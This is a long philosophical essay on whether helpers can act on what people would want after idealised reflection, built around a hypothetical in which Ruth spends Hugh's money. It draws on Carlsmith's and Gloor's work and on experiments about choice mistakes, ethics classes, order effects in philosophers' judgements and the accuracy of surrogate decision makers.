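An older example from the statistician Leonard Savage shows how hard it can be to identify the error. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a man buying a car for about $2,100 is tempted to add a radio for about $94, because the extra cost seems trivial next to the price of the car. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he wouldn't spend $94 on a radio for it. Savage thought the man would realise he had been about to make a mistake. But the man could also conclude from the same prices that he is usually too stingy about small purchases, and that seeing the radio's price next to the car's helped him notice.

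Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and his colleagues that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. This is true when the mistake is a false belief, as it was for the woman who reached for the petrol and tonic. It is much less clear how Hausman's reply applies to the man in the cafeteria, who knows exactly what cake and fruit are. The only sign of error is that his choices are inconsistent, and that doesn't show which choice to correct.

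In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes giving people more opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, instead of trying to work out what they would want if they made no errors. Billy's grandmother could do this by giving him money. But the cafeteria's manager already lets customers have either the cake or the fruit, and she still has to decide which to put at the front.

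## How much reflection is enough, and who decides

Anyone who tries to describe a person's reflection has to choose what the person considers first, just as a cafeteria manager has to put either the cake or the fruit at the front. Nobody can think about everything at once, and the order may affect what the person values at the end.

Suppose Hugh is at sea for a year and nobody can contact him. He has left some money with his friend Ruth and asked her to spend it as he would want if he had thought it over properly. She could repair the roof of his house, or give the money to a clinic abroad, which would do strangers twice as much good as the roof would do Hugh. Hugh gives strangers' interests half the weight he gives his own, so by his present standards the two options are equal. But he has always meant to read two books on how to weigh strangers' interests, and Ruth wonders what he would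 want if he had read them.

### The same books in a different order

One book argues for looking after oneself and halves the weight its reader gives to strangers. The other describes strangers' lives vividly and moves that weight halfway to 1, the weight Hugh gives himself.

| Book read first | Weight at the start | After one book | After both | Value of the clinic to Hugh (roof = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
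| Looking after oneself | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Strangers' lives | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Hugh ends up wanting Ruth to fund the clinic if he reads the book about looking after himself first, and the roof if he reads the other book first. He reads both books in either case, so there is no single answer to what he would want after reading them.

This is the simplest form of path dependence, and it seems common in ordinary life. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a man who meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start medical training. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else that year, he might have read Seneca much later, or with less sympathy.

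The order doesn't always matter. If one book took 0.25 off Hugh's weight and the other added 0.25, he would finish at 0.5 whichever he read first. The order matters in the table because how much each book changes his weight depends on what it is when he starts reading. Real books plausibly work this way too, since a plea for generosity has more to change in a reader who has just become meaner.

A perfect reasoner wouldn't be so easily led, at least in its factual beliefs. Suppose a detective thinks a suspect is as likely to be guilty as not, then finds one piece of evidence that multiplies the odds of guilt by four and another that halves them. By the rules of probability, the odds end up at two to one whichever piece comes first. A realist can think of Hugh's books in the same way, holding that there is a correct weight to give strangers, that the books contain evidence about it, and that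 at least one of the two orders has misled him.

A subjectivist can't say that, because on her view the only correct weight is the one Hugh's reflection produces. She could stipulate that the order in which the idealised Hugh reads the books doesn't affect his conclusion. But there are many ways to make that true, and someone still has to choose among them. He could ignore both books, or he could average the two results, which gives 0.5 and leaves Ruth with the tie she started with.

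Reading the books again wouldn't help Hugh either. If he keeps alternating between them, his weight after finishing the book about strangers gets closer to two thirds each time, and his weight after finishing the other gets closer to one third. Eventually it makes almost no difference which he read first or what he thought at the start, but he never settles, because his view still depends on which book he finished last.

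### Persuasion and manipulation

Ruth might hope to avoid some of this by excluding influences that shouldn't count. A blow to the head could change what Hugh values, but nobody would call the result his considered opinion. Perhaps some books and speeches should be excluded for the same reason, but it is hard to say which.

Carlsmith considers a test for methods of persuasion. If a method would have worked whatever its message, that counts against it. An orator who could talk Hugh into anything hasn't given him much reason to believe any particular claim. Arneson's pill, which replaces a man's love of his family and philosophy with a taste for television, also fails, because a chemist could presumably make a pill that installed any other taste.

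But the test rules out too much. Hugh loves the town he grew up in, and he would have loved a different town if his parents had moved when he was a baby. His attachment doesn't depend on the town's merits, yet few people would say his childhood brainwashed him. A subjectivist also can't appeal to the usual reason for the test. We distrust the orator because a method that works equally well for true and false messages is no guide to the truth, but a subjectivist thinks there is no independent truth about what to value.

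The test also misses some cases. Carlsmith asks us to imagine a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or mistakes in logic, and its effect depends on its content, so the author couldn't have made readers vegetarians instead by changing a few names. Suppose Hugh thinks of himself as an altruist and learns that the novel would convert him too. He might see it as a trap to avoid, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him a better way to live and be glad he had read it. It is unclear whether the Hugh whose wishes Ruth is trying to follow has read this novel.

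His other example is a version of Nozick's experience machine. After trying it, people regularly conclude that time in the machine is the best thing in life, because it gives their brains such a strong reward. Carlsmith stipulates that this reward differs only in strength from what people get from travel, good food or falling in love, which makes it harder to dismiss as an addiction. Nobody thinks people have to avoid those pleasures to find out what they really value, and someone who has never been in love is often a worse judge of it.

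Whether Ruth is manipulating Hugh seems to depend on her motive. She is manipulating him if she gives him the novel because she hopes he will stop supporting charities and lend her the money instead, but not if she gives it to him because she enjoyed it, even if the effect is the same. But her motive doesn't settle what she should include when she imagines Hugh's reflection, since he might have picked up the novel himself in a port, without anyone intending to influence him.

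Her motives do matter in a different way, because she can influence the result, like the surgeon who can choose between a film and a diagram. If she has always admired the clinic, she can put the book about strangers last and then truthfully report that Hugh would have wanted the clinic after reading everything. So it would be useful to set the procedure in a way that doesn't depend on her.

### A procedure that doesn't depend on the person

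Carlsmith looks for such a procedure in three places: in something independent of the person's attitudes, in the person's actual attitudes, and in the attitudes the person would have after idealisation. He finds problems with each.

Carlsmith's best candidate for a procedure that suits everyone is full information, partly because it prevents mistakes about means, as in the case of the petrol and tonic. But philosophers usually want idealisation to do much more. Carlsmith gives the example of Francene, who is choosing a holiday and prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Even if she knows everything about all three cities, there may be no fact that settles which preference she should give up, as with the man choosing between cake and fruit.

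A better reason is that if there are no independent truths about value, someone with full information isn't missing anything, and what he values is up to him. Carlsmith finds this attractive, but it means that full information still leaves the person something to decide. A subjectivist starts from the idea that facts alone can't determine what to want for its own sake, so she has little reason to expect that knowing all the facts would settle it.

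So the procedure has to specify how the person uses the facts. Many philosophers recommend *reflective equilibrium*, in which he adjusts his general principles and his judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But someone has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. In physics we can justify preferring simple theories if they have tended to make better predictions. It isn't obvious why Hugh should apply the same preference to his values, where there is nothing to predict.

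The same difficulty applies to the mood and surroundings in which Hugh reflects. People often say that a person should decide in a cool hour, but Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hot one. Someone who wants Hugh to care about distant strangers will probably want him to imagine their lives with feeling, whereas someone who thinks sentiment misleads people will want him to be calm. Both can describe the state they prefer as the unbiased one.

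The conditions in which someone reflects can affect the result. Philosophers tend to imagine a person with unlimited time and no worries. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, pointed out in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that nobody in such a setting is ill or hungry, so there is nobody to rescue. Many people come to care about others because they feel desperate about the suffering around them, and someone who reflects in perfect comfort might become more interested in designing a future utopia than in relieving pain. Gloor left open whether that would be better or worse.

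A reader of *On the limits of idealized values* objected that people partly use morality to win admiration and attack their rivals, and that it was unclear whether the idealised person should still live among people who do this. Carlsmith replied that when he imagines stepping away from his own life and looking at the whole world, he cares less about what happens to him. The reader answered that this gave him no reason to imagine his own idealised self in the same way. That seems fair, because although detachment from one's own status may be admirable, building it into the procedure means making a value judgement about how people should be.

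### A procedure that the person chooses

If the procedure must contain value judgements, the obvious remedy is to use the recipient's own. Ruth could have asked Hugh before he sailed which books he thought worth reading, whether he trusted his feelings, and whose advice he would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving an AI the aim of doing what people would want on reflection, and he similarly included the wish to be "more the person you wished you were".

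But Hugh may be as undecided about how to reflect as he is about the clinic. He might trust his feelings on some days and his principles on others, depending on something as irrelevant as the weather. Ruth could ask him which he considers more reliable, but the same things might sway his answer. Carlsmith compares this to asking a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by vote.

It also isn't clear why Hugh's opinions about reflection should take priority over his other attitudes. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who wants a colleague to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Most people would side with her wish. But that wish is also a desire, and as Watson argued against Frankfurt's account of freedom, a desire has no special authority just because it is about another desire. Hugh may like the idea of having consistent values, but consistency could require him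 to give up several things he loves. He could treat it as one of his values rather than as a condition that all the others have to meet.

The more serious problem is that this approach leaves no room for Hugh to be wrong about how to reflect. Suppose he endorses a certain kind of reflective equilibrium and then discovers that it would lead him to stop caring about his old friends. He might reasonably decide that the method was flawed because it led to that result. But if his present opinion about methods has the final say, he has no grounds for changing his mind. Some people would also choose terrible procedures. A man might want to fix all his beliefs at twenty-five and never listen to an argument again, or agree to read the egoist novel without knowing what it does.

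### Procedures that approve of themselves

If Hugh might choose a bad procedure, we can't solve the problem by using the one he would choose if he had thought about it more. That would make the standard the choice of an idealised Hugh, and we can't identify the idealised Hugh without already having the procedure we are looking for.

One could use the circularity as a test, by requiring that whoever goes through a procedure ends up thinking it was the right one to use. Carlsmith calls this *self-ratification* and objects that it is far too easy to achieve. If someone brainwashed Hugh into caring only about paperclips, he would probably be grateful, like Arneson after the pill, since he would now think that paperclips are what matter. The egoist novel passes the test in the same way, and reading the two books in either order could pass too. The Hugh who ends with a weight of 0.625 can object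 that the other Hugh read the selfish book last, and the other Hugh can object that this one finished with the sentimental book.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested a safeguard. Several copies of a person go into a locked room to follow a risky line of thought, and a supervising copy reads their conclusion only if they all pass a lie-detector test while saying they came across nothing dangerous. The test would catch a copy who knew something had gone wrong, but not one who had read the egoist novel and sincerely believed it had done him good.

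Requiring self-approval still rules out some procedures. If Hugh would end a procedure wishing he had never gone through it, Ruth has a good reason not to rely on it. But so many procedures would pass that the requirement isn't enough to choose among them.

### Why stop after a thousand years?

A defender of idealisation also has to say how long the reflection lasts. Carlsmith imagines someone telling him that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. Each step in their thinking must be one that another ten copies would approve after considering it for a thousand years. He wonders why there aren't a hundred copies, why they don't have a billion years, and why nobody checks the second group. For any process he describes, he can describe a longer one that might have caught a mistake the first one missed.

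Ruth has limited time because she has to pay a roofer by the spring, and she can sensibly stop thinking when more thought is unlikely to be worth the delay. The problem arises instead for someone who says that the result of the process *makes* things valuable for Hugh. If an arbitrary stopping point changes the result, then what is valuable for him is arbitrary too. Suppose he alternates between his two books, one a week. Even after a billion years of reading, whether the clinic is worth more to him than the roof will depend on whether somebody stops him in an odd week or an even one.

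A realist doesn't have this problem in the same form. For her, longer reflection is better to the extent that it brings Hugh closer to the truth, and no particular length has to be the right one. She needs some reason to think a procedure leads towards the truth, and she can't check its results against a list of correct answers. But she can treat the results of a thousand years of thought as only fallible evidence.

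Gloor doubts that Hugh would know when he had finished reflecting. Gloor expects that even in ideal conditions, reflection would keep feeling like a series of difficult judgement calls, with no moment at which the answers become obvious. A person's uncertainty might never go away. Feeling sure is also a poor signal of having reflected enough, since some people feel sure after reading one book.

Carlsmith gives a simple argument that reflection can't be the whole story. Suppose that what is good is whatever Hugh would believe to be good if he had full information. Now give him full information, and let him ask whether pleasure is good. According to the definition, he should find out what he would believe with full information. But he already has it, so he should find out what he believes, which is what he was trying to decide. There is nobody better informed for him to consult, and he will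 have to make up his mind. (A definition based on what he would *want* might avoid the circle, since people can find themselves wanting something without having decided to.)

### Hoping that the procedures agree

None of this would matter much if all reasonable procedures led a person to the same values. Perhaps Hugh would read thousands of books rather than two, their order would make little difference, and he would end up with the same values whether he trusted his feelings or his principles. This would be *convergence* between procedures, as distinct from convergence between people.

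Nobody knows whether this would happen. Carlsmith, replying to a reader, guessed that where people ended up would depend a fair amount on where they started. *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* considers someone who thinks on his own for a million years, and guesses that he would find the results of his other solitary reflections rather empty. These are guesses about situations no one has been in. But Hugh's two books at least show that more reflection needn't produce agreement, since he forgets his starting point and still goes back and forth forever.

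Agreement between reflection procedures wouldn't be enough. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of a person who learns enough, however careful they are. All the procedures would then agree, and a realist could still say they were all wrong. It is hard to see how a subjectivist could say the same, though Carlsmith also notes that such an idea fits badly with the view that a fully informed mind can value anything at all.

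Some people think we should act as if different reflection procedures converge on the same answer, even if we aren't sure they do. If they converge, a person who sticks to his present convictions may miss the answer. If they don't, no outcome is better than any other, so he loses nothing by reflecting. Gloor rejects the second half of this argument. Suppose Hugh has cared about animals all his life, and a long procedure would leave him indifferent to them. If other procedures would have left him caring as much as ever, he would be giving up something he thinks worth fighting for in exchange for the result of a fairly arbitrary process, which is a loss by his present standards.

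### Agreeing about enough

A more modest hope is that different procedures for reflection would give the same answers to some questions. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so now. Similarly, people who disagree about the best voting system may still all reject one that makes everybody lose.

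In Hugh's case, the order of the books matters only if the clinic would do strangers between 1.6 and about 2.7 times as much good as the roof would do him. With a final weight of 0.625, he wants Ruth to fund the clinic if it would do more than 1.6 times as much good. With a weight of 0.375, he wants this only if it would do more than about 2.7 times as much. If the clinic would do four times as much good, Ruth should send the money under either order. If it would do only slightly more good than the roof, she should call the roofer. The clinic would in fact do twice as much good, so the two orders give Ruth different answers.

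She has to decide which procedures to consult before she can say that they agree. If she includes brainwashing, Hugh's idealised selves won't agree about anything. But she can exclude brainwashing without a theory of manipulation, because it would horrify Hugh and almost everyone else. The choice matters more with borderline influences such as the egoist novel. She can check whether including the novel changes her answer, and if it doesn't, she needn't decide whether it is a trap.

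### Small steps and firm convictions

One reader of *On the limits of idealized values* proposed reaching a better procedure gradually, instead of specifying the perfect conditions for reflection at the start. A person makes a small improvement that he approves of now, and the slightly improved person then decides on the next one. Unlike self-ratification, this requires approval before each change and not only after it. A person who cares about his family would not agree in advance to care only about paperclips, even if he might approve of the change afterward.

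The early steps are easy. If Hugh is exhausted and seasick, he will happily let a rested Hugh on dry land decide about the roof. Another commenter observed that people already do this on a larger scale, for instance when they organise a conference because they expect talking to experts to improve their conclusions. The reader who proposed small steps thought the method soon becomes less useful, because once it has dealt with the most obvious problems, the person still faces hard questions about how to go on. He added that even the early steps involve value judgements, because people have conflicting desires and a change in conditions can strengthen some at the expense of others. A rested Hugh may be more generous, or he may just be more attached to his comforts. Carlsmith agreed that it was reasonable to defer to this method.

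Another weakness of small steps is that Hugh can approve of each change and still end up with views that would have appalled him at the start, as people sometimes do over the course of a career. Ruth could require that the Hugh who left the money with her also approve of every step. This would keep the process closer to him, but he might reject changes only because he hadn't yet learned what the later Hugh knows.

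Gloor's proposal is meant for people who are already sure about some things. In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* (2022), he suggests that part of what people call moral uncertainty might be better described as having *under-defined* values, which don't yet settle the question. Someone may be certain that he wants to help others but have no settled view of what a good life is. Gloor thinks this person can choose a conservative kind of reflection, which works out what a good life is without reconsidering whether to help others. People with less settled values have more to gain from open-ended reflection and risk less by it.

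One worry is that certainty is not a sign of being right. Fanatics are very sure of themselves, and a conservative procedure would protect their convictions as carefully as anyone else's. Gloor allows that deferring to reflection would be wise if realism were true, so his advice is mainly for people who have given up on realism. Carlsmith was sympathetic but thought conservative reflection was less closely tied to confidence than Gloor suggested, since someone very unsure of his values could also prefer it. Such a person might not want to entrust his half-formed character to a process he doesn't understand.

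### Other selves as advisers

Carlsmith's answer is to stop looking for one idealised self with the final say, and to treat idealised versions of himself as advisers while he decides which to listen to. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can leave his body, travel anywhere in space and time, and see what would have happened if things had gone differently. He trusts it partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is, and if it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He can also imagine the ghost copying itself and founding a civilisation to investigate what matters. He trusts its members less as they become harder to understand, much as he distrusts a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

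On this view, Carlsmith partly creates his values by making the choice, and doesn't only discover them. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self, and that what he would become under certain conditions was just another fact for him to respond to.

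It is hard to say what makes such a choice more than a whim, and Carlsmith admits he hasn't worked this out. One commenter questioned whether it needed to be more, since people have to start from some desires and instincts, and nobody asks whether his taste in food is correct. Another pointed out that there is no neutral standpoint for choosing one's advisers. Hugh didn't choose whatever leads him to trust a calm ghost over a passionate one.

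This seems to be the best answer for a person thinking about his own life. It doesn't need a perfect procedure or a final stopping point, and it explains why reflection never seems to relieve people of the need to decide. But it is less helpful to Ruth. If the right values for Hugh depend partly on a choice he hasn't made, she can't discover them by understanding him better. She could choose an adviser on his behalf, but on this view that choice is one only Hugh can make.

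### What a helper can use

Ruth can choose between a roof and a clinic without knowing what ultimately makes things valuable for Hugh, so a much rougher standard may be enough. Christiano (2012) had a similarly modest aim in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, where he tried to specify a goal for an AI precisely. He claimed only that the goal was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it wouldn't obviously lead to disaster, and not that it was adequate for controlling an AI.

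For most decisions, Ruth can start by asking what Hugh would want if he were rested, had the relevant facts, and had heard the main arguments on both sides. Following Gloor, she can leave alone anything Hugh has been sure of for years, unless it rests on a mistake he would recognise. Then she can check whether the answer changes if he hears the arguments in a few different orders and moods. If it doesn't, she has a good reason to act on it, even though she can't say which procedure is right or when it should end.

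If the answer does change, she should leave the decision to Hugh if she can. A tarpaulin would keep out the rain until he gets back, and the clinic may still need the money next year. He could then read both books, or neither, and make up his own mind. Waiting means that people who could have been treated this year won't be, but it is often the only way to avoid deciding for him what sort of person he would have become.

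If the roof is about to fall in and the clinic is about to close, Ruth can't wait. She has to choose, and what Hugh would want on reflection doesn't settle the matter. She can go by her own view of what is good without overruling him, because some reasonable version of him would have agreed with either choice. She could get the same result by picking the order of books that favours the clinic and telling Hugh it was what he would have wanted, but then he would have no way of knowing that she had made the decision.

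## What studies show about reflection and about predicting what others want

Ruth had to imagine how two books would affect Hugh. Psychologists and economists can give people something to think about and watch what they do next, though seldom for longer than an afternoon. Each standard a helper might adopt relies on guesses about people, such as whether thinking changes what they want and whether anyone else can predict the result. Researchers have tested some of these guesses, but no experiment can show which standard a helper should adopt.

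### People shown their own inconsistencies

Savage thought that a man tempted to add a radio to his new car would realise on reflection that he had been about to make a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people see their own choices this way. They described several rules for choosing between gambles to 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Under one rule, someone who picks a gamble from a set of three must also pick it when choosing between it and either of the others. Participants could let a rule choose for them or choose for themselves, and they accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time. They accepted the opposite of each rule only about 10 per cent of the time, which shows they weren't just agreeing to everything.

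They then chose between gambles for real money, and often broke the rules they had accepted. For example, someone might pick a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but switch to the $6 gamble when the $7 one is removed. The $7 gamble is worse than the $10 one, so it is odd that removing it changes the choice. People who had accepted a rule were no more likely to follow it than people who hadn't.

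Finally, the experimenters showed participants each rule next to the choices that broke it, and let them change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither. In 47 per cent of these conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule. They gave up the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent. The first figure is encouraging for anyone who wants to help people get what they would want on reflection, because these participants corrected themselves by a standard they had accepted. A helper who made the same correction for them wouldn't be imposing her own standard.

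But people might revise their choices only because an experimenter has drawn attention to them. To rule this out, we need to know how often people also revise their choices to fit a silly rule, such as the opposite of a sensible one. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and found that people were clearly more willing to revise for the sensible rule than for its opposite in only two of six cases. These were the rule about sets of three and transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. So few people had accepted some of the opposite rules that the reanalysis could have missed real differences. But Nielsen and Rehbeck had also studied a third rule online, and people changed their choices to fit that rule and its opposite equally often, 31 per cent of the time.

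Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people, using only the rule about sets of three. Participants who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect therefore seems real for this rule, but much smaller than the first experiment suggested.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the silly rules had made the sensible ones look better than they were. They left out the silly rules, and chose gambles that a person might have a reason to pick in breach of a rule. In this pair from their experiment, a single random draw decides what both gambles pay:

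| Chance of the draw | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and the second only 38 per cent. One of the rules therefore requires everyone to prefer the first. But someone who takes the first has a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing and learning that the second would have paid €30. Someone who takes the second can miss out on at most €21. A person who hates this kind of regret could understand what the rule requires and still take the second gamble.

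The main analysis covered 237 people in Bonn, who could revise all their choices whether or not they had broken a rule. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional, though for gambles like the pair in the table, mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common. The experiment differed from Nielsen and Rehbeck's in several ways, which makes it hard to tell what produced the different result. But a helper can't assume that a person who breaks a rule of rational choice would be grateful to have the choice corrected.

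### Consistent, but with what?

Even when people make their choices consistent, they may not be uncovering a preference they had all along. Francene, whose preferences among three holiday cities are circular, can become consistent by giving up any one of those preferences. If she gives up a different one each time someone asks, a friend can't use her answers to decide where to book.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments. They then showed the students pairs of their answers that seemed to conflict and asked whether the answers ought to match. They hoped the revised choices would be closer to what each student would want under ideal conditions, and cited Railton, who invented Lonnie-Plus, as one source of this idea. As a check, they also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers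 that already matched. The 237 students who returned two to four weeks later to repeat the exercise revised conflicting answers 46 per cent of the time and matching answers 1.9 per cent of the time.

By the end of the second session, these students' inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 per cent of the number possible to 8.4 per cent. Circular preferences like Francene's had fallen from 38.1 per cent of the possible cases to 5.3 per cent.

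If the students had been moving towards one settled set of preferences, their revised choices should also have matched across the two sessions. Choices in the two sessions matched 68.1 per cent of the time before revision and 72.2 per cent after. Most of the students saw different sums of money in the second session, which explains some of the disagreement, but even among those who saw the same sums the figure rose only from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent. Reflection removed most of the conflicts within a session but only a little of the disagreement between sessions.

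When the students revised an answer, they said 45.7 per cent of the time that their first answer had been a mistake, and 38.4 per cent of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret the second explanation as a sign that thinking helped the students understand their preferences better. It could equally mean that the preferences were new, and that different questions would have produced different ones.

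These experiments support helping people according to their idealised preferences when they have made a mistake they would recognise at once. They give less support to the idea that each person has a single set of reflective preferences for a helper to find. They also suit a helper who relies on endorsement, because she can point out the conflict and let the recipient decide what to change, as the experimenters did.

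### A class on eating meat

Some people care far more about whether eating meat is wrong than about gambles for small sums. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels arguing that eating meat is wrong, and discussed it for fifty minutes. The other group read and discussed an article by Singer on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a short video on their topic.

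The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the second. In a questionnaire about a week after the discussions, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the second. Cokelet and Singer had expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change, partly because his earlier research found that philosophy professors condemn meat more often than other professors but report eating it about as often.

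The change also seems to have lasted, with no sign of a rebound during two months of monitoring, according to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a follow-up study by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 730 students read Rachels's article, and half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. Students again ate less meat. A separate team, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, reported in 2023 that students who had heard a single lecture on meat, health and the climate were still buying less meat three years later.

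But it is not clear that the arguments were responsible. The Riverside students had no assigned reading in defence of eating meat, although their teaching assistants presented both sides in discussion. The assistants who led the discussions about meat were all vegetarians, and some told the students so. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they don't know which part of the teaching made the difference. In the follow-up study, 39 per cent of students pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. According to Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the proportion ranged from zero to 81 per cent across classes, and teaching assistants thought social pressure was a likely reason for the variation.

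Suppose a friend is collecting lunch for one of these students, who usually orders chicken, and wants to get her what she would choose after studying the ethics of meat. If the class only moved students away from meat, about 45 in every 52 meat purchases (87 per cent) would still have been made after it, so the friend should probably still bring chicken. The class did change what some students bought, and recommending reflection makes sense only if such changes are possible. But for reflection this brief, what a person wants now is usually a good guide to what she would want afterwards, so a helper who follows actual preferences and one who follows idealised preferences will mostly bring the same lunch.

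### Whether reflection removes arbitrary influences

Ruth's answer depended on which book Hugh read first. Professional philosophers seem a good group for testing whether careful thinkers notice this sort of influence and correct for it.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested philosophers and non-philosophers on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Most people object more to the push, but both groups were more likely to judge the two versions alike if they read about the push first. The order even affected whether the philosophers afterwards accepted the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

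This last result is a problem for reflective equilibrium. A philosopher who follows that method may start from a judgement that depends on the order in which she read the cases, and then adopt a principle to match. A colleague who read the same cases in the opposite order may end up with different views that fit together just as well as hers.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave some participants a chance to correct themselves by making them wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The study used trolley cases and a version of a well-known problem about a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. People tend to choose a programme that will certainly save 200 of them over a gamble on saving everyone, but they tend to choose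 the gamble when the same outcome is described as 400 people dying.

The order and wording of the cases affected philosophers at least as much as other academics. Waiting and thinking didn't reduce either effect. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these issues did no better, nor did those who said they already held a stable opinion.

These results support the worry about path dependence, since people reached different views because they saw the same cases in a different order. They count most against a helper who thinks that asking for a considered opinion is enough to remove such effects. They don't favour a helper who relies on her own view of what is good, because the order in which she met her own arguments may have affected her just as much.

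People can reflect by comparing their own answers as well as by pausing. In the gambling experiments, people saw their conflicting answers side by side, and many then changed one. A philosopher who saw that she had judged the same programme differently under two descriptions might also change one of her judgements, but like Francene, she would still have to decide which one to give up.

### From an afternoon to a lifetime

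Defenders of idealised preference usually imagine someone who has all the relevant facts and years, rather than an afternoon, to consider them. Both they and their opponents can therefore dismiss experiments whose results they dislike by saying that the participants hadn't reflected enough.

When the Cornell students revised their answers, agreement between their two sessions rose by about four percentage points. That trend is too short to show what further revision would do. Agreement could reach 100 per cent after about seven more rounds if each raised it as much, but it could also level off at 75 per cent, or fall once the students began to question things they had taken for granted.

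We also have reason to expect later reflection to differ in kind from earlier reflection. People who check their answers for the first time find slips, such as a misread percentage, and are glad to correct them. The questions that remain are harder, like the one in Hugh's two books. A study in which people happily fix their slips is therefore weak evidence about whether they would be as happy with the results of a thousand years of thought, or whether they would agree with each other by then.

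The closest evidence on long reflection comes from experts, since many philosophers have thought about trolley problems or eating meat for decades. The order in which specialists see cases still affects their judgements, and ethicists, on the evidence that Schwitzgebel and colleagues review, behave no better than other people of similar background. But philosophers weren't randomly assigned to their field, and they may have been unusual to begin with. They can also answer a survey in a hurry, without drawing on what they worked out years ago. These studies therefore show that long training doesn't reliably protect quick judgements from order effects, but not that long reflection fails.

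An influence that survives brief reflection may also survive longer reflection, so Ruth has some reason to check whether Hugh's answer would change if the arguments came in a different order. She has no comparable evidence for a confident claim about what he would want after reading everything.

### Guessing what someone else wants

When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would want, assuming that they know the patient well enough to answer.

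David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler tested that assumption in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, mostly relatives. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma or advanced dementia, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

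Random guesses about whether a patient would accept or refuse a treatment would be right half the time, so 68 per cent is not impressive. In later work, the same researchers suggested that a rule based only on what most people want in a given situation might predict patients' wishes about as well as their relatives do. Perhaps relatives know a great deal about the patient, but little that helps them predict whether the patient would want a ventilator.

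In *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (2001), Angela Fagerlin and colleagues studied how people predict what life-sustaining treatment someone else would want. In one study, 60 college students made predictions for a parent. In another, 361 elderly outpatients' chosen surrogates made predictions for the patients. The surrogates also said what they would want for themselves. Their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's.

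Projection is sometimes reasonable. If a daughter and her father would give the same answer to seven questions out of ten, she will be right about him 70 per cent of the time by reporting her own wishes, which is slightly better than the surrogates in the review. Fagerlin and colleagues also found that people predicted correctly more often when they projected than when they departed from their own wishes. But projection fails when the two people differ, as when a surgeon who would want blood gives it to Marta, and those are the cases where it matters most whose wishes the doctors follow.

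Some of the relatives' errors may also arise because people's own answers change. The Cornell students' choices matched only about 70 per cent of the time after a few weeks, so they could hardly have expected their parents to predict them perfectly. Investments and ventilators are very different subjects, but if people's answers about ventilators also change from month to month, a relative who correctly predicts last month's answer will sometimes be wrong about this month's.

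Helpers who aim at idealised preferences have a harder task than these relatives. The studies measured how well people predict actual preferences, by comparing each prediction with what the patient said. Nobody can check a prediction of what Marta would want with full information, because there is no fully informed Marta to ask. A helper could therefore project her own wishes onto Marta for years without finding out.

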